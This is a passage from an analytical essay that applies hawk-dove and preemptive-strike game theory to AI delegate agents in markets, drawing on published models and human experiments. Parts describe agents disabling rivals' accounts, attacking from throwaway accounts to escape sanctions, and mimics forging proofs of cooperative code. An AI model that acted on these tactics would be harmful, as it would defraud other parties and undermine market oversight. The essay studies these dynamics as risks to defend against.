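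A market of delegates that starts with mostly retaliators can therefore stay that way when some aggressive agents enter. If aggressive and compliant agents come first, the customers of a developer that later offers a retaliator will do worse than other developers' customers, even though all customers would do better if the whole market switched to retaliators.

### Cheap fights and cycles

In the previous section, hawks took over completely when the cost of an injury fell below the value of the prize. Retaliators change that result. With V = 4 and C = 2, two fighters each earn 1 on average, so a retaliator gets 1 against a hawk, while a dove gets 0. A few retaliators can spread in a population of hawks because they earn 1 against hawks, as hawks do, but 2 against each other.

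Hawks can still do well for a while. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of hawks, doves and retaliators. The hawks exploit the doves and grow from 33% to about 48%. But as doves become scarce, hawks mostly meet other hawks and retaliators, so they decline and eventually disappear, leaving about 95% retaliators and 5% doves. An observer who measured the market when hawks were at their peak would draw the wrong conclusion about which disposition competition favours in the long run.

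After the hawks have gone, the share of doves can drift upwards again, and at C = 2 hawks can return once doves make up only a little over a third of the population. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, described the same kind of cycle in the 1973 game. They assumed that the prize was worth more than the risk of injury and found that a population starting with all five types ended up with only retaliators. Random fluctuations could then let mice accumulate until other types invaded, after which the cycle might begin again.

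When fights do little harm, retaliators become established more easily because they lose little by punishing hawks, but a peaceful population is also easier to invade. More harmful fights protect an established peace better but can prevent it from arising at all.

### Repeated meetings

A retaliator must be able to hit back during the dispute, which a delegate often cannot do. For example, it may not learn that a rival used a false reservation to get a delivery slot until the slot is gone. If the two will meet again, however, it can respond next time. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which an agent behaves peacefully in the first dispute and then copies what the other side did in the previous one.

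Suppose two delegates have repeated disputes over a prize. In each one, both decide at the same time whether to hold back or try to grab it. If both hold back, each earns 2 on average. If both grab, they fight and each earns −3. If only one grabs, it gets 4, and the other loses 1 because it prepared for a deal that never happened. After each dispute there is a 90% chance of another, so a pair has ten disputes on average.

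Two tit-for-tat agents earn 20 each over the whole relationship. A hawk that meets a tit-for-tat agent earns 4 in the first dispute and −3 in each later one, for an expected total of −23. With the same payoffs, a hawk in a tit-for-tat population does worse than a tit-for-tat agent if pairs average more than 1.4 disputes, so retaliation deters hawks even when relationships are short.

An agent that grabs only every second time is harder to deter. It takes the prize, lets the other side take it back in the next dispute, and starts again. When pairs have ten disputes on average, it earns about 16.3, less than the 20 that tit-for-tat agents earn from each other. It would earn more than they do if pairs averaged fewer than three disputes. If its victim lost only the prize, this agent would come out ahead however long the relationship lasted, because tit-for-tat would take back exactly what the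 agent had gained, and only later. To deter such an agent, a response has to make it lose more than it took.

Tit-for-tat is also open to the slow erosion that affects retaliators. In a population of tit-for-tat agents nobody grabs, so an agent that never hits back also earns 20 and can spread by drift. So can a more patient agent that hits back only after two grabs in a row. If a few "suspicious" agents then arrive, which grab in the first dispute and copy the other side afterward, a tit-for-tat agent gets into an endless exchange of grabs with them and earns about 13.7. The patient agent lets the first grab pass, after which both sides are peaceful, and earns 17. The patient agents therefore spread. The suspicious agents spread too, because they earn 22 from each patient agent, while patient agents earn only 20 from each other. Together, the two types can displace tit-for-tat, although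 neither could alone.

If agents never make mistakes, every fixed rule for repeated disputes has an alternative that differs only in its response to an act nobody in the population commits. Selection cannot favor one rule over the other until a newcomer commits that act, and by then the alternative may have become common. Testing delegates only against well-behaved partners has the same limitation, because a delegate that would hit back and one that would hand over the prize produce identical records.

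### Errors and forgiveness

Delegates will sometimes make mistakes. One may misread a routine price change as a breach of an agreement, or send a threat that its principal never intended. If this happens once between two tit-for-tat agents, neither of which set out to start a feud, each will keep copying the other's last move. The victim grabs the prize in the next dispute, the first agent retaliates in the one after that, and so on.

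The feud continues until there is another mistake. If the agent whose turn it is to hit back fails to do so, peace returns. If the other agent grabs out of turn, both start grabbing at once and fight in every dispute, until a further mistake changes the pattern again. Over a very long relationship, the pair spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in alternating grabs and a quarter in open fights. Its average payoff per dispute is

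(2 + 4 − 1 − 3)/4 = 0.5,

instead of the 2 it would earn without mistakes. It is also less than the 1.2 that agents earn in the ordinary mixture of hawks and doves. Rarer mistakes only make each phase last longer, and don't change the average.

The loss is much smaller in shorter relationships. If each agent makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions, a pair has an 18% chance of at least one mistake in ten disputes. Feuds are therefore mainly a problem for delegates that deal with each other constantly, such as the delegates of a supplier and its main customer.

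Forgiveness shortens the feuds that mistakes start between retaliators. If an agent that has lost the prize to a grab forgives it a quarter of the time, a mistake leads to three more grabs on average before one of the two agents forgives and the feud ends. Without forgiveness, the feud might continue for hundreds of disputes.

The drawback is that forgiveness also benefits agents that grab on purpose. A hawk that repeatedly meets this forgiving agent loses 1.25 per dispute, compared with 3 against strict tit-for-tat. An agent that grabs only now and then matters more, because it can accept the punishment and return to peace. A single grab gains it 2, but if the other side retaliates, it loses 3 because it gets −1 instead of 2. In a long relationship, it therefore gains from the grab if the other side forgives more than a third of the time. A delegate in this example could forgive often enough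 to end most feuds fairly quickly, but not much more often.

An agent that knows it made the mistake can do better by accepting one retaliation without hitting back, which ends the feud at once. This works when a delegate has sent something by accident, because it can find the error in its log. It doesn't work when a delegate has misread the other side, because each then believes the other started it. A shared record of what happened would help in that case, just as the booking record helps two delegates agree on who the owner is.

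Accidental attacks also favor doves over retaliators. If agents attack by accident in 1% of disputes, retaliators fight back and lose 3 on average each time, while doves leave. This gives doves the same 0.03 advantage they would have if hawks permanently made up 1% of the population.

### What a restrained delegate needs

A delegate that holds back unless attacked must be able to recognise an attack. Maynard Smith and Price assumed a sharp line between conventional and dangerous tactics. They argued that evolution could more easily produce a snake that never uses its fangs in certain situations than one that uses them only up to a certain intensity. Boxers similarly distinguish fair from foul blows. For delegates, a rule such as "never interfere with another agent's accounts" is easier to follow than "be only moderately forceful", and a breach of it is harder to mistake for hard bargaining.

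The delegate also needs a sanction it is willing to use. Maynard Smith and Price noted that threats can settle many contests from a distance, as in cattle, which stamp and bellow and have dangerous horns. But purely symbolic fighting would not be stable, because individuals that ignored the symbols would win. The delegate's sanction could be refusing further business, filing a complaint or claiming a deposit rather than attacking in return, as long as the other side loses more than it gained.

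Choosing when to use the sanction is harder. In Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 table, the best response to a hawk is to retreat at once. If agents learned to recognise and avoid hawks, looking like a hawk would become an advantage. They suggested that this may be why some animals' threat displays resemble insane rage, and that selection should then favour animals that sometimes test whether the threat is real. A delegate that gives way to anyone who seems out of control will also encourage others to pretend that they are.

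Maynard Smith pointed out that the success of retaliators rested on the assumption that two restrained animals could settle a contest satisfactorily. If delay reduced each side's payoff by 1, peaceful agents would earn 1 per encounter, and hawks could invade a population of retaliators and doves once doves exceeded 57% of it, rather than 71%. Agreeing on a quick way to settle disputes, such as a coin toss or a queue, therefore also protects the population against hawks.

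As long as each delegate bears its own losses from retaliating, a principal does better with a dove and can leave the fighting to others. Suppose a marketplace refunded the average loss of 3 to any delegate that had fought back against an attack. Doves would no longer have an advantage over retaliators, although drift could still increase the doves' share. A rare retaliator in the mixture of hawks and doves would earn 1.2, as much as everyone else, and with a slightly larger refund it would earn more and could spread. But the marketplace would have to know who attacked first, or hawks would claim the refund too.

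Retaliation doesn't help a delegate that can no longer respond after the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price estimated that if a single dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, instead of 10%, the hawk strategy would be evolutionarily stable, because attacking first would decide most contests.

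## Preemptive attack and the advantage of striking first

In the hawk-dove-retaliator game, retaliators keep hawks out because a retaliator always has its full strength when a fight starts, so a hawk that attacks one faces an equal. A clever attacker would try to weaken its rival before the fight. For example, a delegate that wants a rival's delivery slot might get the rival's account blocked before either has claimed the slot, and the rival may then be unable to respond.

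A preemptor is an agent that attacks before its opponent has shown what it will do. Its success depends largely on s, the probability that the target of a first strike survives and can still fight. The classic game in effect assumes that s is 1, so it understates the danger of aggression among agents that can surprise each other.

### A model with a first strike

The following model is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. It keeps the prize V = 4 and the injury cost C = 10, and has three types: preemptors, doves and retaliators.

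A preemptor strikes at once, whoever it meets. The strike disables the target with probability 1 − s, in which case the target loses 10 and the attacker takes the prize. The target survives with probability s. A surviving retaliator fights back, and each side gets (V − C)/2 = −3 on average, as in any fight between equals. A surviving dove gives way unhurt, and the attacker takes the prize. When two preemptors meet, each strikes first half the time, and the one that is hit fights back if it survives. Doves and retaliators share the prize peacefully with each other, as before.

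A preemptor that attacks a retaliator therefore earns

(1 − s)V + s(V − C)/2 = 4 − 7s,

and the retaliator earns

−(1 − s)C + s(V − C)/2 = −10 + 7s.

When two preemptors meet, one gains 4 and the other loses 10, whether one disables the other or they fight it out. Each is equally likely to win, so a preemptor averages −3 in these encounters whatever the value of s.

| | Against a preemptor | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
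|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptor | −3 | 4 | 4 − 7s |
| Dove | −10(1 − s) | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −10 + 7s | 2 | 2 |

Hawks are missing from the table because a hawk does no better than a preemptor against any opponent. A hawk starts the same fights but gives up the advantage of surprise. If s = 1, a first strike never disables anyone, and hawks and preemptors earn the same.

### When preemptors spread

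Retaliators earn 2 from each other. A lone preemptor among them earns 4 − 7s, which is more than 2 if s is below 2/7 (about 0.29). For any V and C, the threshold is V/(V + C).

In a population of preemptors, everyone earns −3. A lone retaliator earns −10 + 7s, where s is its chance of surviving a first strike. This is less than −3 for every s below 1, so retaliators can never invade, because they get into the same fights as preemptors but never land the first blow. A dove can do better than a retaliator because it doesn't fight if it survives. It loses 10(1 − s) on average, which is less than the preemptors' loss of 3 when s exceeds 0.7, or (V + C)/(2C) in general.

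| s | Lone preemptor among retaliators, who earn 2 | Lone retaliator among preemptors, who earn −3 | Lone dove among preemptors, who earn −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | −8.6 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −6.5 | −5 |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | −4.4 | −2 |

If s, the probability that a target hits back after being attacked, is below 0.29, a preemptor does better than a dove or a retaliator against every possible opponent. Preemptors then take over from any starting mix, and everyone loses 3 per encounter when they could have earned 2. Attacking first is still the better strategy when targets hit back a quarter of the time, even though an injury takes away two and a half times the value of the prize.

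If s lies between 0.29 and 0.7, a population of retaliators and a population of preemptors can each sustain itself, so history decides which one a market gets. Suppose a population contains only these two types, and let p be the share of preemptors. Preemptors earn more than retaliators when

p > (7s − 2)/5.

At s = 0.5, retaliators persist as long as preemptors make up less than 30% of the population. Above that threshold, the population shifts towards preemption. The threshold rises to 58% at s = 0.7 and falls to just over 2% at s = 0.3.

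Doves weaken the retaliators' position. Doves and retaliators earn the same when nobody attacks, so the share of doves can rise by drift. Doves must exceed 71% of the population before a rare attacker can profit at s = 1, but only 43% at s = 0.5. In a group of twenty delegates, a single dove's descendants have a one in fifteen chance of exceeding 71% before they die out, and a one in nine chance of exceeding 43%. Hawks that enter a population of doves and retaliators settle at 40%, but at s = 0.5 preemptors replace everyone.

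If s is above 0.7, doves can invade a population of preemptors, and the two types settle into a mixture with a preemptor share of V/(C(2s − 1)). That share is two thirds at s = 0.8, half at s = 0.9, and the familiar 40% at s = 1. Established retaliators can still resist preemptors, but retaliators cannot invade the mixture because they do worse than doves whenever someone attacks. The outcome therefore still depends on the starting population, although the bad outcome is less bad than when s is below 0.7.

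Better defences may also come too late. If s is 0.2 when delegates first enter a market and preemptors take over, raising s to 0.6 afterwards does not dislodge them, because neither doves nor retaliators can invade. If s had been 0.6 from the start, a market of retaliators could have kept the preemptors out.

### Comparison with published models

A search found no published evolutionary model that varies the strength of a first strike. The closest is Maynard Smith and Price's estimate that hawks would be evolutionarily stable if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury. With their payoffs, the illustration's two thresholds are s = 0.375 and s = 0.8. If we treat a 90% chance of injury as s = 0.1, preemptors should take over, which agrees with their estimate. Their simulation used a 10% chance, or s = 0.9. At that value, doves should be able to invade a population of attackers,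 and attackers should fail among retaliators. Both happened in their simulated contests. The match is only rough, because their animals exchanged many blows and could also be scratched, but it suggests that the illustration's results don't depend on the details of its setup.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analyse a bargaining game in which players choose their moves deliberately. They find that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if the cost of conflict is small and the first mover's advantage is large. Otherwise it makes the other side more inclined to hold back. The illustration has a similar reversal. In a population of doves and preemptors, a preemptor earns 2 + 5p(1 − 2s) more than a dove. This lead grows with the share of preemptors, p, if s is below one half and shrinks if s is above it. The cost of conflict affects only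 the size of this effect, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's game it helps determine the direction.

### What sets s for AI agents

There is little direct evidence on how often an AI delegate could hit back after an attack, so what follows is mostly reasoning from the model. To respond, a delegate must survive with its permissions intact, notice the attack, identify the attacker and still be able to act against it. Suppose it survives 90% of strikes, notices 80% of those it survives and identifies the attacker in half of the cases it notices. It can then hit back 36% of the time, which is only just enough to deter preemptors. Perfect backups, which would let it survive every strike, would raise the figure to 40%. Identifying the attacker 80% of the time would raise it to 58%, even if the delegate still survived only 90% of strikes.

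An attacker does equally well whether it disables its victim or leaves it not knowing whom to blame, because neither victim can retaliate, though the second may have lost only the prize. For example, a delegate that never learns why it lost a booking will not retaliate, whatever its disposition. Attribution could therefore matter as much for deterrence as survival does, and backups don't help with attribution. Hammond and colleagues list undetectable threats among the security risks of multi-agent systems.

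False alarms are the opposite problem. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) describe how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw five American missiles on his early-warning system in 1983, guessed that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. A retaliator that responds to a false alarm has, from the other side's point of view, struck first. A delegate that gets better at noticing attacks by becoming more suspicious will make this mistake more often, which cancels some of the gain in deterrence.

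A firm could help its delegate survive by running copies in several data centres, much as the Cold War superpowers put missiles on submarines so that an enemy could not find and destroy them all in one strike. If each copy had only a 10% chance of surviving a strike, independently of the others, four copies would give a 34% chance that at least one survived, above the 0.29 threshold. But identical software has identical weaknesses, and Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures as a risk. If 80% of strikes exploited a flaw that all copies share, s could not exceed 0.2 no matter how many copies there were. A firm whose delegates run on different models would be harder to disable.

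If a strike takes effect before the target can react, the target has to rely on a later sanction, such as a claim against a deposit. That works only while the attacker still has something to lose. An agent that attacks from a throwaway account is almost as safe from punishment as one that disables its victim.

Speed also decides who goes first when two preemptors meet. One that strikes first in 60% of these meetings, instead of half, earns 1.4(1 − s) more per meeting, which is 0.7 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 1. Selection among preemptors would therefore favour faster attacks when s is below 1, although the pair still loses 6 between them.

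Easy copying helps both attackers and retaliators. It lowers C, as the section on the hawk-dove game explained, so attackers have less to fear from a fight. It also raises s, and retaliators keep preemptors out if s(V + C) is greater than V. If backups halve the loss from an injury from 10 to 5, V + C falls from 14 to 9, so s has to rise by more than half to leave retaliators as safe as before. Suppose s was 0.35 without backups, above the threshold of 0.29. Backups raise the threshold to 0.44, so preemptors can invade if s rises only to 0.4. If s rises to 0.7, retaliators are safer than they were.

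An attacker's own backups reduce what it can lose from retaliation, while its target's backups determine whether the target can retaliate. A delegate is therefore in the best position to attack when it has excellent backups and the delegates it deals with have none. Giving everyone access to cheap, reliable recovery would protect a market better than recovery that only large firms can afford.

In the model, a secret backup protects retaliators as well as a public one would, because it lowers preemptors' actual earnings, which selection acts on. But an opponent that reasons about whether to attack responds to what it believes about s. A secret backup can deter it only if it suspects the backup exists, and a false claim to have a backup might also deter it.

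### Attacks for gain and attacks from fear

An agent may attack to get the prize or because it expects the other side to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the second motive with a homeowner who confronts a burglar. Both have guns, and each is tempted to shoot first, even if neither wanted to shoot anyone.

The model separates the two motives. In a population of preemptors and retaliators, a preemptor's average lead over a retaliator is

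(1 − p)(2 − 7s) + 7p(1 − s).

The part with 2 − 7s comes from meetings with retaliators and measures the gain from attacking a partner who would have shared. It is positive only if s is below 0.29. The other part comes from meetings with preemptors, where striking first in half of the meetings is better than always being hit. It is positive for every s below 1. At s = 0.5, attacking a peaceful partner leaves an agent 1.5 worse off than sharing, but a preemptor does 3.5 better than a retaliator when it meets another preemptor. The two effects balance when preemptors make up 30% of the population.

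Attacks for gain are a problem only where targets can seldom respond, but attacks from fear can persist even where attacking a peaceful partner leaves the attacker worse off, as long as enough others attack. An agent that attacks from fear might stop if it could be sure that the other side was unable or unwilling to strike, but the same assurance would make the target more attractive to an agent that attacks for gain.

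### Experiments on preemptive strikes between people

Psychologists and economists have tested the fear motive in games where an attack brings no prize. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each of two participants 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pressed it within 60 seconds, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen and made the other lose 1,000, and the victim could no longer strike back. Almost half pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two could press it, so that person had no reason to fear an attack but could still harm the other. Only one participant out of 26 pressed it.

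This comparison is the clearest evidence that the attacks came from fear rather than spite. The second version is small, but a difference between almost half and one in 26 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Whether striking was a mistake depended on what the others did. Striking cost 100 yen if the other participant held back. If the other participant also struck and was equally fast, striking was worth 450 yen more on average than waiting to be hit. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have struck if they thought the chance of an attack was above 18%. Almost half did attack, so the fear of being attacked was justified, but only because so many participants shared it.

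*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University and lower stakes. Each student received 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked. The share who attacked fell to 19.3%. With these payoffs, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of being attacked exceeds one third, so the drop is consistent with people responding to how much they stand to lose by waiting. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, including the time limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stakes. Men attacked more often than women, 30% against about 5%.

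Both studies also divided participants into arbitrary groups, in the later one by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other group (29% versus 32% in the 2013 experiment, and 19.3% for both in the later one). Being able to attack seems to matter more here than belonging to a rival group, at least when the groups have no history.

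Group size affected how often players struck first in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016). Individuals and groups of three played each other, with fifty decisions in each of the four combinations. About 40% of individuals struck other individuals, and groups struck other groups at almost the same rate, but groups facing an individual struck about twice as often. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that people would fear groups more than individuals. They suggest that a group had more to lose, since a strike cost each of its three members 400 yen, or that groups wrongly expected the lone opponent to panic. Neither explanation has been tested. If the first is right, a firm with many delegates could be quicker to strike at a small rival than the rival would be to strike at the firm.

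In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016) varied how far participants saw their own group as the attacker or the defender in a conflict. The wish to protect the group predicted retaliation and led participants to attack other groups preemptively if those groups posed a potential threat. When the experimenters removed that threat, there was full peace.

### Strikes over many rounds

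Players in a single-round game have no time to build trust or prepare a defence. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim lost its earnings, had much lower payoffs from then on and could no longer strike. Across four versions of the game, they found no pure nastiness, but a strong fear of it led up to 80% of participants to strike. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Extra rounds can increase fear, because players have more to lose and must worry about every future round, but they also give players a chance to learn that the other side is peaceful.

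Abbink, Dong and Huang extended this game so that a victim could sometimes hit back, which makes their experiment the closest human counterpart to a change in s. In each of twelve rounds, players earned a few Australian dollars and could buy a "rocket" for one dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, only the victim lost their earnings and future prospects. If both had the same number, both players lost theirs. Nobody could gain money by striking, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of others would never have bought a rocket.

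In the basic version, a strike occurred in 13 of 29 pairs. All 13 were among the 17 pairs in which one player got ahead at some point, and nine of them struck immediately. The 12 pairs that stayed level throughout had no strikes. People held back when retaliation was certain and mostly attacked when it was impossible.

This is consistent with the finding that only one person in 26 attacked a harmless opponent, because a player with fewer rockets could catch up and become dangerous later. In a version where one side began half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be level, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. Of these, 15 took place when the gap was only half a rocket, while most of the peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. The stronger player seems to have felt safe only if the weaker one could not overtake it soon. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found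 a similar motive in a bargaining game in which one side was growing stronger. Wars were less frequent when the shift in power was smaller, and communication and repeated interaction also made them less likely.

Delegates could face such a shift whenever a rival is about to receive a better model. A delegate with no reason to attack an equal might strike before the upgrade, while it still had the advantage.

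Two other versions of the rocket game reduced the number of strikes. When players could not see how many rockets the other had, only 3 of 29 pairs had a strike, and one of the three attackers later said it was a mistake. In 16 pairs, one player had been ahead without knowing it, and none of these players struck. Uncertainty about whether the target could respond deterred players more than open competition, which always revealed when an attack was safe. Players spent about the same on rockets whether or not they could see each other's totals.

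In the remaining version, one player again started half a rocket ahead, but the two could also bargain over seven dollars in every round until someone struck. Strikes fell from 21 of 30 pairs to 7 of 26. In the model's terms, the chance to keep bargaining makes the prize for attacking smaller, because a partner is then worth more intact than disabled.

Some attacks are harder to explain by fear. Three players in the basic version struck in the last round, when nobody could threaten them any more, and Abbink and colleagues think this may have been spite. But 82% of rocket buyers in the two versions where players started equal said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate others. People may describe their own motives too kindly, but the pattern of strikes mostly fits what the buyers said.

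### What the experiments cannot show about selection

In the button games, the rocket game and the game by Abbink and de Haan, an attack won no prize. Without a prize, V is zero, and so is the threshold V/(V + C). In the model, a preemptor therefore could not invade a population of retaliators that had any chance of hitting back. These games provide evidence about attacks made out of fear but almost none about attacks for gain, the kind that threatens peaceful populations directly.

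A one-shot game also measures only how many people attack at a single moment, which is at most a starting point for selection. If half the players in the 2013 game strike, a striker earns 1,175 yen on average and someone who holds back earns 1,000, so a population that copied whatever paid better would move towards everyone striking. In the 2017 game, with 19.3% striking, a striker earns about 861 yen and someone who holds back about 904, so the same process would lead to nobody striking. Mifune and colleagues point out that their game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides attack and one in which neither does, much like the model at intermediate values of s. With their payoffs the tipping point is 40% striking, almost exactly the share of individuals who struck, so that single measurement would be almost no help in predicting where selection would lead.

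The participants' fear also came from outside the laboratory. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* suggests that people learn to believe they must defend themselves by living among groups in conflict, and that this belief has little to do with an inherited taste for attacking outsiders. The experiments don't show how the belief would fare if players were copied according to their earnings. In Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, the two players know nothing about each other and play only once, so an attacker never meets the victim again or gets a bad reputation.

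Selection might not distinguish fear from greed either. Fearful and greedy delegates that strike the same targets leave the same number of copies. They differ when they meet a plainly harmless delegate, because the fearful one shares the prize and earns 2, while the greedy one takes it and earns 4. In a market with many obedient doves, the first attackers could act out of fear, but greedy attackers would then outcompete them.

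## Reputation, inspection and dealings between copies

Conditional restraint works better when an agent can tell whom it faces. In the stable mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, a lone retaliator has an average payoff of zero. If it could recognise hawks and leave, its average payoff would be 1.2, the same as that of the hawks and doves.

However, an agent can earn more from the same knowledge by exploiting doves. If it leaves when it meets a hawk and takes the prize when it meets a dove, it earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Knowing about the other side can therefore favour either restraint or aggression, depending on what agents learn and how they use it. A delegate might look up the other side's past disputes, inspect its code, or know that both are copies of one model.

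### A reputation for winning

Many animals watch their neighbours fight and later treat the winner and the loser differently, which biologists call eavesdropping. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added an eavesdropper strategy to the hawk-dove game and kept the usual payoffs. An eavesdropper knows only whether its opponent won or lost its last encounter. It gives way to a winner and escalates against a loser.

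This rule works well at first. In the ordinary mixture, hawks won their last encounter 80% of the time and doves 30% of the time, so the last result is a good clue to an opponent's type. A lone eavesdropper earns 1.8, 50% more than everyone else, so eavesdroppers spread.

Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the mix of strategies at which the population settles. With V = 4 and C = 10, the mix is 40% hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% doves. Eavesdroppers have replaced most of the doves, and hawks are as common as before. Fights break out in 33% of encounters instead of 16%, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.37. Each agent gained when it started checking records, but all are now worse off than when nobody checked.

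Eavesdroppers do avoid some fights. Agents now escalate 63% of the time, so 40% of encounters would end in a fight if their choices were unrelated, but only 33% do. The increase in aggression outweighs this effect. *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, in Scientific American, quotes Johnstone's explanation that a good reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". In the example, a hawk that has just won gets 4 from the next eavesdropper it meets, while one that has just lost gets −3. Because 46% of opponents are eavesdroppers, a win is worth an extra 3.2 in the next encounter. It also makes further wins more likely, which brings the total extra value to about 4.1, slightly more than the prize itself.

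Eavesdroppers still increase fighting when penalties are higher. At C = 40, they raise the share of encounters that end in a fight from 1% to almost 4%.

These results assume that both sides are equally strong, so a victory does not help predict who would win the next fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, assumed instead that the stronger animal always wins and that each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. They studied groups of three, in which one animal watches the other two fight and then takes on the loser. In this model, eavesdropping always reduces fighting, because a weaker animal learns that it should not challenge the winner. The effect disappears if all animals are equally strong.

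Experiments with people fit the second model better. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes a study by Przepiorka and colleagues in which a credible reputation for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict and players formed a hierarchy. The paper's own experiments, which used one-off encounters, gave results consistent with that study.

The effect of a public record of won disputes, then, depends on why delegates win. The record would help the weaker side settle early if delegates usually win because their principals have better evidence or more money, but it would mostly give delegates a reason to fight over minor matters if they win because they happened to send the first message.

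A public record may also encourage fighting while agents are still building it. In Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting*, players fight a series of battles, and some players are automatons that always fight with full force. Rational players copy the automatons in early battles to intimidate later rivals. They gain from this only if a single player ends up with the fearsome reputation. If several have it, they may wear each other down until one is left. A new market of delegates with public records could go through a similar period of fighting, even if it calmed down later.

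### A reputation for hitting back

Retaliators need a different kind of record, one that tells attackers that the target will fight. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, modelled an owner who meets a passer-by. The passer-by can leave the owner's property alone or take it, and an owner who loses it can yield or fight, which is costly for both. If the prize is worth 4 and a fight costs each side 3 on average, taking pays unless owners fight back more than four times in seven, or 57% of the time. (For first strikes the threshold was only 29%, because an agent that held back there still got half the prize.)

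Once the property is gone, an owner has no reason to fight unless later passers-by will hear about it. Earlier models gave passers-by this information automatically. Berger and De Silva found that if looking it up even slightly reduces a passer-by's payoff, deterrence is never an evolutionarily stable strategy. If all owners fight back, passers-by gain nothing from checking their records, so they stop checking. If nobody takes anything, owners who would yield can become more common by drift, as doves do among retaliators.

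When passers-by could see only how an owner had responded to the last attack, the population reached lasting deterrence from most starting points, provided that getting this information reduced payoffs only a little compared with fighting. One reason is that passers-by who check a tough owner's record leave that owner alone, so the owner seldom has to fight to keep it. When passers-by could see how often an owner fought, deterrence always broke down. Owners probably then fight just often enough to count as tough, which makes them all alike and gives passers-by no reason to check.

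The result suggests that a marketplace should publish less about its agents than it could. But individuals in Berger and De Silva's model switch to whichever strategy is currently best and don't copy successful peers. Selection among delegates works partly by copying, so their population might not reach the same equilibrium.

Deterrence through reputation also seems to depend on weak institutions. In the simulations of *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, groups whose members fight for their honour survive where the authorities are ineffective, even in very tough environments. Honour cultures and aggressive cultures depend on each other much like predators and prey. If delegates behaved the same way, a market whose operator settled disputes quickly would have fewer agents that fight to protect their reputations.

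Markets that keep different records may have trouble dealing with each other. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2019) compares groups in which people earn respect by punishing offenders with groups in which they earn it by cooperating. Either system can prevent exploitation within a group, but in the paper's model, moving people from a punishing culture into a cooperative one can cause widespread conflict between the two. Similarly, a delegate that punished a cheat could look strong on one platform, while another platform that recorded only who had used force would list it as an aggressor.

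### Secret handshakes and mimics

An agent's code, unlike its record of past behaviour, partly determines what it will do next. If delegates could prove to each other which code they run, some could cooperate only with proven cooperators. In 1990 the economist Robson described the evolutionary effect as a "secret handshake", in which a few newcomers share a signal that the rest of the population doesn't notice. The newcomers cooperate with each other but treat everyone else as the rest of the population does.

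Agents that can prove they run the same code could free a market from preemptive attack, which retaliators cannot do. Suppose everyone is a preemptor and earns −3. A new type shares the prize with agents that prove they run its code and attacks everyone else. It earns −3 against preemptors, as they do against it, and 2 against its own kind, so it earns more than preemptors however rare it is.

An agent that has to wait for the proof while a preemptor strikes does no better than a retaliator and cannot spread from a small share. A marketplace could solve this by checking agents before it lets them deal with anyone.

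Mimics, which show the same proof as cooperators and then attack, are harder to deal with. They do as well among cooperators as preemptors do among retaliators. If an agent that is struck first can fight back only a fifth of the time (s = 0.2), mimics spread until the proof is worthless and everyone's payoff returns to −3. At s = 0.5, cooperators that hit back when possible keep mimics out as long as mimics are rare. Inspection therefore works best among agents that could also defend themselves.

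Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each individual in their model has preferences, which may differ from its real payoffs, and a level of sophistication, which carries a fitness penalty. When two individuals meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it does, it sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. Without deception, both see each other's preferences correctly.

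Heller and Mohlin reach two main conclusions. Except in special cases, a population can be stable only if its members maximise their combined payoff whenever they meet. The argument is the secret handshake again, because a type that wasted payoff on its own kind would lose out to a newcomer that behaved in the same way towards others but cooperated with itself. Stability also requires that the gain from cheating be smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools the least sophisticated opponent, taken at whichever level makes the ratio smallest. (The condition applies to games in which players can punish a cheat.)

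In repeated disputes where two restrained agents earn 2 each and an agent that grabs the prize from a restrained one earns 4, cheating yields a gain of 2. If deception lowers the deceiver's payoff by 0.5 per dispute and works half the time, the deceiver loses an average of 1 per success. This is less than the gain, so restraint is not stable. If better checks reduce the success rate to 20%, the average loss per success rises to 2.5, and restraint is stable.

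Deception may take very little effort for software, because once someone finds a way to forge a proof, every copy can use it. Better checks spread just as easily, so it isn't clear whether easy copying helps deceivers or checkers more. The model also assumes that equally sophisticated individuals always understand each other, and its first conclusion depends on this. Two equally capable AI models may well be unable to understand each other at all.

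### What delegates can verify
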